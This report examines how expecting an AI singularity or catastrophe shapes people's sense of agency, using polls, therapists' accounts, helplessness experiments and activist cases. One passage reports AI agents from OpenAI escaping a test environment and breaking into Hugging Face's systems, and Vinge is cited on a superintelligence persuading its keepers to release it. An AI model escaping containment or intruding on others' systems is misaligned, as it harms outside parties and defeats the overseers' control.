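# How belief in a coming singularity affects people's sense of agency

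## What people believe about a coming singularity, and what a sense of agency is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far more capable than people change the world faster than people can foresee or control. Some writers hope for it and some fear it. Among people who expect it within their lifetimes, some feel helpless, some become frightened and start to campaign, and some calmly carry on with their work. How much the belief itself explains these reactions is disputed. The dispute is about people's sense of agency, which here means their belief that what they do can affect what happens to them and to the world. There is little direct evidence about AI, and researchers rely a good deal on older work about nuclear war and climate change.

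The singularity is distinct from transformative AI and existential risk. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which could happen without a singularity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person can expect a singularity without expecting either outcome.

### From Good to Vinge: three beliefs in one word

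Accounts of the singularity usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was also hopeful about the machine, and opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction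 of an ultraintelligent machine".

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" before Good's paper, in a conversation about accelerating technical progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied it to superhuman intelligence. He thought this intelligence might arise in computers, in large computer networks, or in people, through close links with computers or through biology. Once such minds drove progress, they would speed it up, partly by creating even more capable minds. He called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

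People tend to conflate three logically independent beliefs about the singularity: that it is near, that it will be bad, and that nobody can alter it. Good thought ultraintelligence was near and desirable, but he attached the condition that the machine be docile, which designers might or might not achieve. Vinge argued for each belief separately. He expected the singularity soon because computer hardware was steadily improving, but he granted that this argument could fail. There might never be a singularity if single neurons do far more computing than most of his contemporaries supposed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right. He argued that it would be bad by analogy, mainly with how people treat animals. He suspected that extinction, one possible outcome, might not be the most frightening.

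The claim that nobody can prevent the singularity had a different basis, which was competition. Vinge thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that outlaws the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that confinement would work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find advice for them that led to its release. But he did not conclude that people are powerless. Human beings start the process, he wrote, and have some freedom to set its initial conditions, just as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that it may be hard to know which push is the right one. He proposed projects that would strengthen human thinking with computers, including chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a machine. So "nobody can alter it" combines two claims,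 and one can think, as Vinge did, that nobody will prevent the singularity but that people can affect how it turns out.

People who know the subject treat these beliefs as separate to some extent. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 answers, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated each belief separately. 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (which Field defines as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists), is too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

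The answers clustered, but loosely. Respondents who regarded future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would work. Field contrasts them with a group who regard it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth or so must have agreed both with that and with the statement that AGI is too far off to worry about. Because only one in ten people responded to the survey, the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession, but they are better evidence of how individuals combine these beliefs.

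### How common the belief and the worry are

By September 2026, the concern had spread beyond enthusiasts to AI executives and politicians. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), several current and former employees of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, had warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post in favour of slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace the work. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which President Trump rejected because he thought America should lead the race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington headlined by Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Sanders's complaint there, that the public had had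 "virtually no input into the AI revolution", was as much about agency as about AI.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it at effectively zero.

The wider public's answers depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" and lets people answer that they are more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 US adults chose "more concerned" and 9% "more excited". The share choosing "more concerned" was 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of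 AI* (2026) adds that a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned for the first time, and that 71% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades.

These large numbers concern AI in daily life, so someone who dislikes chatbots at the bank can give the same answer as someone who expects extinction. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 5,119 adults, from February, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over twenty years and 16% expected a positive one. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expected a negative one and 23% a positive one.

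In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73% is hard to interpret, because "could potentially" covers even remote threats, and a person who gives extinction one chance in a hundred may reasonably be very concerned about it.

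In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This question has the same difficulty, but it is still useful for tracking change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In an older YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, people ranked the causes somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern.

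A better measure of belief comes from a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Blaze, 17% thought that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines gave the combined figure of 63%, and about a quarter of that group thought destruction almost certain.

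None of this is yet belief in a singularity in Good's sense. The survey that comes closest to testing for that belief is by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its wording calls for some caution. Most Americans surveyed believed that someone will develop superhuman AI, but few expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI at the level of a human expert leads quickly to superhuman AI. The institute writes of a "perceived inevitability", but nearly three quarters of respondents wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similarly mixed views among 2,051 adults surveyed in mid-September. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and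 most thought the United States must develop it faster than China, which suggests that many people accept Vinge's argument from competition.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, based on a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, reports that 57% thought they had little or no control over how AI is used in their own lives. About six in ten wanted more control, while 17% were comfortable with what they had. This kind of control is personal, such as control over an employer's screening software or a phone's settings. A person may have none of it and still believe that voters could force a change in national policy.

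Trust in institutions is a rough proxy for that larger kind of control, and trust is low. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted the companies. Yet 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Many people must therefore favour a remedy while doubting the institutions that would have to apply it. All these figures come from what people told pollsters they believed or wanted, so they are not evidence of what anyone did.

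### Sense of agency and the beliefs it contains

Neuroscientists use "sense of agency" more narrowly, to mean the feeling of causing one's own movements and their immediate effects, such as turning on a light by flipping a switch. Someone can have that feeling and still be convinced that nothing she does will affect the future of AI. This report is about the wider belief that one's actions can affect the future. That belief has several parts, and a person can lose one while keeping the others.

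Suppose a hospital pharmacist expects superintelligent AI within ten years, fears it, and is thinking of writing to her representative in favour of compulsory safety tests. Her *self-efficacy* is her belief that she can carry out a given action. If she is confident that she could write a clear letter and get it to the right office, she has self-efficacy for letter-writing. She may have none for technical research on AI safety, because self-efficacy is specific to each action rather than a general trait of confidence.

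*Response efficacy* is the belief that taking the action would reduce the threat. The pharmacist may know that she can write the letter but think that safety tests would catch nothing important. In that case, evidence about the tests might help her, but a writing course would not.

*Collective efficacy* is the belief that one's group can reach its goal by acting together. She might think her own letter would make almost no difference and still believe that her professional association could get the tests into law if thousands of its members wrote in the same month.

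*Fatalism* is the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. If the pharmacist is a fatalist, she thinks the letter is pointless, and so are the association's campaign, the law, and the work of engineers inside the companies. This is a much stronger belief than thinking that she personally can do little. Fatalists can also be optimists. An enthusiast who is sure that superintelligence will cure all disease, no matter how anyone builds it, is a fatalist too.

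### A high probability of disaster is not a low power to change it

It is tempting to pass from "disaster is very likely" to "there is nothing to be done". The inference is invalid, and a little arithmetic shows where it goes wrong. Let *q* be the probability that governments agree on a strict treaty on AI, *a* the probability of disaster without the treaty, and *b* the probability of disaster with it. The overall probability of disaster is then

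P = *q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

Imagine two people who both put P at 83%. The first gives the treaty a 10% chance and thinks disaster is 20% likely with it and 90% likely without it: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83. The second thinks disaster is 83% likely with or without a treaty. A poll that asked only how likely disaster is would not distinguish them. But the power to change the outcome is the gap between *a* and *b*, which is 70 percentage points for the first person and zero for the second. Vinge's argument that a ban merely lets someone else get there first is about this gap. Whether people accept it doesn't determine how likely they think disaster is.

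Someone can think disaster is almost certain and still believe that the right action would prevent it. Suppose she believes that a treaty would remove the danger entirely, that disaster is certain without one, and that governments have a 1% chance of agreeing. She will put the risk at 99% because she doubts governments will agree, although she is sure the treaty would work. Only an estimate of 100% would rule out that confidence, because if the treaty has any chance of being agreed, disaster must then be certain even with it. The 17% who told Public First that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity did not necessarily mean 100%. A low estimate, on the other hand, limits what anyone can achieve, since nobody can cut a 1% risk by more than one percentage point.

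The gap between *a* and *b* measures the effect of a treaty, not the effect of one pharmacist's actions. If her letter raised the chance of the treaty by one in a million, it would lower the risk of disaster by seven in ten million on the more hopeful person's figures. Whether that is worth an evening depends on what is at stake and what else she could do with the time. Her response efficacy for the letter can therefore be tiny while her faith in collective action is large, and neither follows from her estimate of P.

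People may not follow this logic. Someone who hears every week that disaster is probable might well come to feel that it is inevitable, even though a probable disaster may not happen. Psychologists who study beliefs about the end of the world have begun to gather evidence on whether people react this way.

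## The view that expecting catastrophe leaves people powerless

Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, thinks prophecies of doom harm people by convincing many of them that disaster is certain and has no solution. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* describes a post he wrote while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote. He granted that a risk may be real even if talk of it frightens people, and that fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions. But he argued that talk of AI doom does the opposite, making most people who hear it feel powerless.

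He made a narrower claim in May 2026, saying in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that "a small proportion of high school students" are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. He gave no data for either claim. He also warned that the heads of AI companies have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful, though he has an interest in the argument himself as executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI company.

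People can hold this view even if they think the danger is real. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who studies people's relationships with machines, compared AI anxiety to depression over climate change in the New York Times in 2026. People feel that things are "deeply amiss", but action may feel "futile, so the depression becomes ...", as quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Writers on climate change call a similar state eco-paralysis. LeCun blames the forecasters, so his remedy is to discredit them. Turkle's comparison suggests that this would not be enough, because people can also feel powerless about a real problem.

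### What therapists report

Turkle's remarks appear in an article about therapists that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic as *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. Candice Thompson, who has practised for more than 17 years and mostly treats high-achieving technology workers in Silicon Valley, described clients who worry about their careers and about the future of humanity. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her working life. Rachel Wood, a therapist in Colorado who teaches colleagues about the psychological effects of AI, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential concerns about it, and about half said yes.

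Half of the therapists said yes, but a psychologist with forty clients could truthfully say yes because of just one of them. Therapists who choose to attend a workshop on AI may well be the ones whose clients have already brought it up.

Therapists also use the word "existential" more broadly than people who write about existential risk, often to mean worries about meaning or identity. Wood's clients grieve over a change that seems to them irreversible and too fast to absorb, and many people wonder what value they have left to offer as AI takes over their tasks. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, sees software engineers who feel they have lost the most interesting part of their work now that AI writes the code. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose told the Washington Post of a kind of existential terror, but according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), learning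 that companies can copy anyone's face and voice set it off. A person can have any of these worries without expecting a catastrophe.

Most of the distress seems to be about more immediate things than catastrophe. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's annual AI Index, told the Post that most anxieties about AI concern the present. In Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report, the New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman says that the fear he hears most often is of becoming useless. Justin Matthews, a therapist in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), sees more clients who are anxious about AI than before and attributes much of this to uncertainty about jobs. Emma Kobil, a trauma counsellor in Denver, told CNBC that her clients' fear of being left behind is worse because the technology seems so fast and so far out of anyone's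 control. People can have all these worries without ever having thought about extinction, which makes it harder to blame expectations of doom for the powerlessness that therapists see.

Some evidence comes from outside the clinic, but it has a similar problem. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about addiction to chatbots. They used language models to sort the posts by theme and another program to estimate the emotions in each post. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. This gives Turkle little support, because the researchers had put posts about existential risk under the heading "Autonomy and Sense of Control". A post about a machine that might manipulate people went under that heading whether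 or not its writer felt helpless. The result shows that people on these forums write fearfully about powerful AI, but it is little evidence that they feel unable to affect it.

Clinical reports have a more general weakness because they describe only people who sought help. Sun also has clients who are enthusiastic about AI, but people who worry about it and cope have no reason to see her about that worry. But finding a therapist and keeping appointments takes some initiative, so the people whom despair has made most passive may never reach one. Therapists could therefore overestimate how common the distress is and still underestimate how passive it makes people.

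It is also hard to know whether the despair or the expectation of catastrophe came first. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, people who already have a disorder such as generalised anxiety may feel distress about AI more acutely. An anxious person may also seek out frightening predictions. Therapists who meet a client after both the anxiety and the belief have set in can't easily separate the two.

Still, therapists see real cases that surveys would miss. The polls by Pew, YouGov and Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, which doesn't distinguish someone who has barely slept for months from someone who worries only when asked. Rare cases would be hard to find even with a better question. If expecting a catastrophe severely affected one American adult in a thousand, a poll of 2,000 would include about two of the more than 250,000 people affected nationwide. The therapists' reports are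 good evidence that such people exist. They are enough to support LeCun's claim about a small proportion of students, but not his claim that most people feel powerless.

### How the expectation could lead to withdrawal

Neither LeCun nor Turkle spells out how expecting a catastrophe would make a person passive. Their remarks, together with those of the therapists, suggest a sequence like this:

1. The threat is so vast that anything one person does looks tiny beside it.
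2. No single act visibly reduces it.
3. Effort therefore seems pointless.
4. Plans that pay off only after many years lose their value.
5. The person withdraws, from the problem and perhaps from other people.
6. Having withdrawn, she never sees an effort succeed, so nothing corrects her belief that effort is pointless.

In this sequence, the pharmacist would lose faith that her letter could do any good (her response efficacy), but she need not doubt her own abilities. She would also lose that faith for a bad reason. If her letter did help to get a law passed, she would probably never know, since the representative would have received many others. Seeing no effect therefore tells her very little about whether the letter helped, although it may discourage her a great deal.

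Some people who expect catastrophe give up on long-term plans. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, an AI researcher who was then at Google, sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. He also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to bring "an Eden of abundance and bliss". The second group stopped saving without any despair, so the behaviour alone is poor evidence of powerlessness.

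A calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose a 30-year-old woman thinks there is a probability *p* that money will be useless to her by retirement, because she will be dead or everything will be free. A dollar saved for retirement is then worth only (1 − *p*) times its usual value to her. If *p* is 20%, her savings lose a fifth of their value, which is little reason to stop saving. If *p* is 95%, they lose nearly all of it, and she can sensibly stop even if she has a strong sense of agency. She might give the money to a campaign for safety laws instead. Similarly, students who leave university over AI may be abandoning a long-term plan to work on the danger.

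A person who stops saving because they see a 95% chance of catastrophe may be acting sensibly on a bad forecast. The view holds only if expecting catastrophe also leads people to give up on efforts that could still do some good. The evidence for withdrawal itself consists of clinical impressions. Matthews told CBS News that people caught up in catastrophic thoughts lose touch with their values and are no longer present with their friends and family. The claim that withdrawal then keeps itself going usually rests on much older evidence from animals.

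### Learned helplessness

Learned helplessness is passivity after exposure to harm one could not stop. The psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier described the classic experiment in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967). They held sixteen dogs in a harness and gave them a series of electric shocks. Eight could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight received shocks of the same number and length, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage.

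A day later, the researchers gave each dog ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape in at least nine trials. Only one of the eight unshocked dogs failed that often, and none of the dogs that had controlled the panel did.

Pain alone can't explain this, because the dogs that controlled the panel had suffered as much as the dogs that didn't. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned in the harness that nothing they did mattered, and still expected this in the box, where it was false. A dog that lies still never discovers that jumping works, which is the trap at the end of the sequence above. Seligman, Maier and James Geer later showed a way out by dragging helpless dogs over the barrier on leads until the dogs began to jump on their own. Earlier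 success also protected dogs in a second experiment in the 1967 paper, where those that had learned to jump the barrier before the uncontrollable shocks kept jumping afterwards.

Nearly fifty years later, Maier and Seligman decided that they had the theory backwards. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argued that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The evidence came largely from Maier's work on rats. Prolonged shock makes a rat passive by activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. If the rat can stop the shock, by turning a wheel for example, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats that had stopped the shocks were later as passive as rats that had been unable to. When researchers activated it during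 uncontrollable shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

It is very uncertain whether this carries over to people, but if it does, it weakens LeCun's case against the forecasters. Under the 1967 theory, someone might learn helplessness from hearing repeatedly that nothing can be done, and refuting the message might undo the damage. Under the 2016 theory, the person lacks experience of making a difference, and refuting the message does not supply it. This theory fits the end of the sequence, where withdrawal does harm by depriving people of that experience, better than it fits the beginning.

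Reading a forecast is also very different from receiving inescapable shocks. The dogs were shocked repeatedly and found that nothing they did stopped it. Someone who reads that AI will probably kill everyone has felt none of the harm and has not yet tried to prevent it. She can also dispute the forecast. The Decoder quotes a member of an online group for people worried about AI who reminded the others that "experts are wrong all the time".

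The psychologist Donald Hiroto (1974) exposed students to a loud noise that some of them could stop and others could not, then gave them a new task in which moving a knob would end the noise. Students who had been unable to stop the noise earlier did worse, as dogs had in similar experiments. Hiroto also told some students that success in the new task depended on skill and others that it depended on chance, and those told it was chance were more passive. So what people hear about their control over a situation can affect how hard they try, at least for a short time in a laboratory. However, these students were responding to a noise they could already hear and had many chances to stop, rather than to a prediction of catastrophe.

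A failed campaign may be the closest parallel to the harness in the helplessness experiments. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the companies carried on. According to the helplessness theory, someone who signed the letter and saw it fail should be at greater risk of helplessness than someone who has only read the forecasts, and each further failure should increase that risk.

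### Pseudoinefficacy

A person can also lose heart when her efforts do work. In a series of experiments reported in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga asked people about helping children in need, and told some of them about other children they could not help. Helping felt less good to the people who knew about these other children. The researchers called this a false sense of inefficacy, because the child who receives help gains just as much either way.

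They were mainly measuring feelings, and a person can give without feeling good about it. In an earlier experiment that measured donations, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars and let them donate any of it to a charity. People who read only about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who also saw statistics on hunger affecting millions gave $1.43. The researchers proposed a different mechanism, that statistics make people think analytically and so feel less sympathy, but awareness of a vast problem again reduced help for one person.

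The same thing could happen with AI. A teacher who could show her pupils how to spot a faked video may feel that the lesson is trivial if AI is going to kill everyone. She would be wrong to drop it for that reason, because the pupils would benefit from it next week whatever happens in twenty years. But the parallel is not exact. In the experiments, what happened to the children who couldn't be helped did not affect the child who was, whereas extinction would kill the teacher's pupils too. If she thinks extinction is likely, she has some reason to discount the benefits they would get from the lesson late in life.

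Pseudoinefficacy also differs from what therapists describe, which is severe distress in a few people. If the experiments apply to AI, many people who are not distressed, and who don't think disaster is certain, may be slightly less keen to do small useful things because they are thinking about the larger problem. This effect would be too mild for anyone to see a therapist about it.

### Distress and action together

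The people whose messages provoked LeCun's post were not obviously passive. An X user had copied the messages from the chat forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. According to The Decoder, one person described "months of grief", another had spent six months in a panic to save their family, and a third had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Some of them may have done nothing beyond joining the forum, but even that meant looking for others who wanted to stop the disaster.

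One of the clients in the New York Times article fits the view even less well. She is a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days. She explained that her mind tricks her into believing she will be safe if she keeps thinking about a danger. This is nearly the opposite of helplessness, because she was overestimating what her worrying could achieve. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are beyond her control. She also uses an app called 5 Calls to ask her elected representatives for stronger safeguards on AI, so she can evidently accept that much of the outcome is beyond her control and still try to influence it.

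LeCun's own post describes people whom fear of AI had moved to act. He complained of a "relatively small number of radicals" who had rich and terrified donors and so much influence over policymakers that "it has become necessary to oppose them". His two claims, that expecting doom makes people give up and that people who expect it are too influential, can both be true only if the expectation affects people differently.

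## The view that alarm moves people to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people do nothing about AI mainly because they don't believe it could kill them. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it, and that governments should agree to stop work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares blame softer warnings for leaving people idle. They hope their book will make readers act, whereas LeCun would expect such a book to make them give up.

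### The case for plain warning

Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people judge how serious a danger is partly by watching the person who describes it. If a speaker seems ashamed to say that AI could kill everyone, listeners treat the idea as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official turned out to have a much greater worry, that a superintelligence would wipe people out in a process that might start within three years.

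Soares also thinks that a mild proposal undermines the warning behind it. The California bill SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. When politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance said AI regulation would help China or established companies, he concluded that they had never understood the bill as a response to something that could kill everyone. He argues that someone who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report, and that listeners notice this.

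The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both accounts.

Soares puts more weight on the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public. Their silence complicates the argument, because they had read the undiluted warning and apparently took it seriously, so something other than disbelief kept them quiet. Soares hoped that a bestseller would help by making the subject normal to talk about.

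PauseAI, whose members' messages provoked LeCun's post, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people don't believe the warning because they have heard many predictions of the end of the world, all wrong so far, dislike thinking about their own deaths, and assume that someone competent is in charge. The group compares them with survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001, who waited six minutes on average before they started to leave the towers. It says that even people who accept the arguments about AI mostly end up "carrying on with their days as if they have learned nothing".

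The comparison with the towers is limited because anyone there who finally believed in the danger could head for the stairs. PauseAI partly concedes this, granting that stress can paralyse people as well as motivate them, and that someone who grasps the problem may feel too small to tackle it. It offers such people things to do, such as writing a letter, going to a protest or giving money.

People can't act on a danger they don't believe in, but they may do the same things for other reasons. The pharmacist could write to her representative in favour of safety tests because she has seen faulty software in her hospital, without thinking about extinction. Belief in extinction matters more when the remedy requires a large sacrifice. A ban on superintelligence would delay whatever medicines and wealth it might bring, and a senator who puts the risk at one in a thousand might vote for annual reports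 but against a ban. PauseAI thinks people need much less certainty than the book's title suggests. It counts a 1% chance of killing eight billion people as equal to 80 million certain deaths, so by its reasoning even someone who is 99% sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong has reason to want drastic action.

### The Harvard survey

A plain warning can change what people believe, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and took audience questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed the same short questionnaire before and after.

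Participants chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%). This overstates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

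People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to move further:

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The groups started with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than people who knew the arguments well. The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence because it comes from two people, and attendees rated their own expertise.

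The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

The survey measured only belief. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone later wrote to a representative, gave money or changed jobs, or whether the new estimates lasted a week. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the report on the talk's effects.

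The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers correspond to the risk without a treaty in the earlier example. The survey did not ask about the risk with one. An attendee who raised her answer from 50% to 70% could also have become more hopeful about a treaty, or she could have decided that nothing would help. Nearly all attendees wanted to make the risk a global priority, which suggests that most thought it could be reduced, but nearly all of them had thought so before Soares spoke.

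### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies acted on their worries by publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development deliberately, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

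A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. This is a clear case of an alarmed person acting, but his alarm came from an event, and he had already heard the arguments for years. The breach may have added names to the letter without being the reason for it, since a joint statement by employees of rival companies probably takes longer than a week to organise.

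Some of the signers listed in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) were frightened. David Clyde of OpenAI commented that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Others were calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely ones. Only 70 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day left a comment, so it is unclear how many signed out of fear and how many out of prudence.

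Soares welcomed the statement as progress but complained that it was "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Soares's sentence was better on the merits, but that the word "stop" would have led many people not to sign. He thought the organisers had said about as much as they could while still getting so many important people to sign.

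If Mowshowitz is right, the letter is evidence against the idea that softened warnings leave people idle, because a softened warning got more than 1,200 people to sign. But signing is a small act, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed too. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Soares could also reply that the letter was meant to move the government, and that mild wording had not saved SB 1047.

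### Hunger strikes and changed plans

Other people have made much greater personal sacrifices. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company leave the race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, while Reichstadter continued for several weeks. Neither company met their demands. In their letter ten months later, the employees asked for tools that could enforce a mutual promise like the one Trazzi wanted, but there is no evidence that the strikes influenced the letter.

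A few students have left university. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left MIT because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate, and had become a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Soares told The Atlantic the same month that he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Yet he is still trying to change the future, and so is Yudkowsky, who wrote in a 2022 post about "Death with Dignity" as though humanity had all but lost, and later wrote the book.

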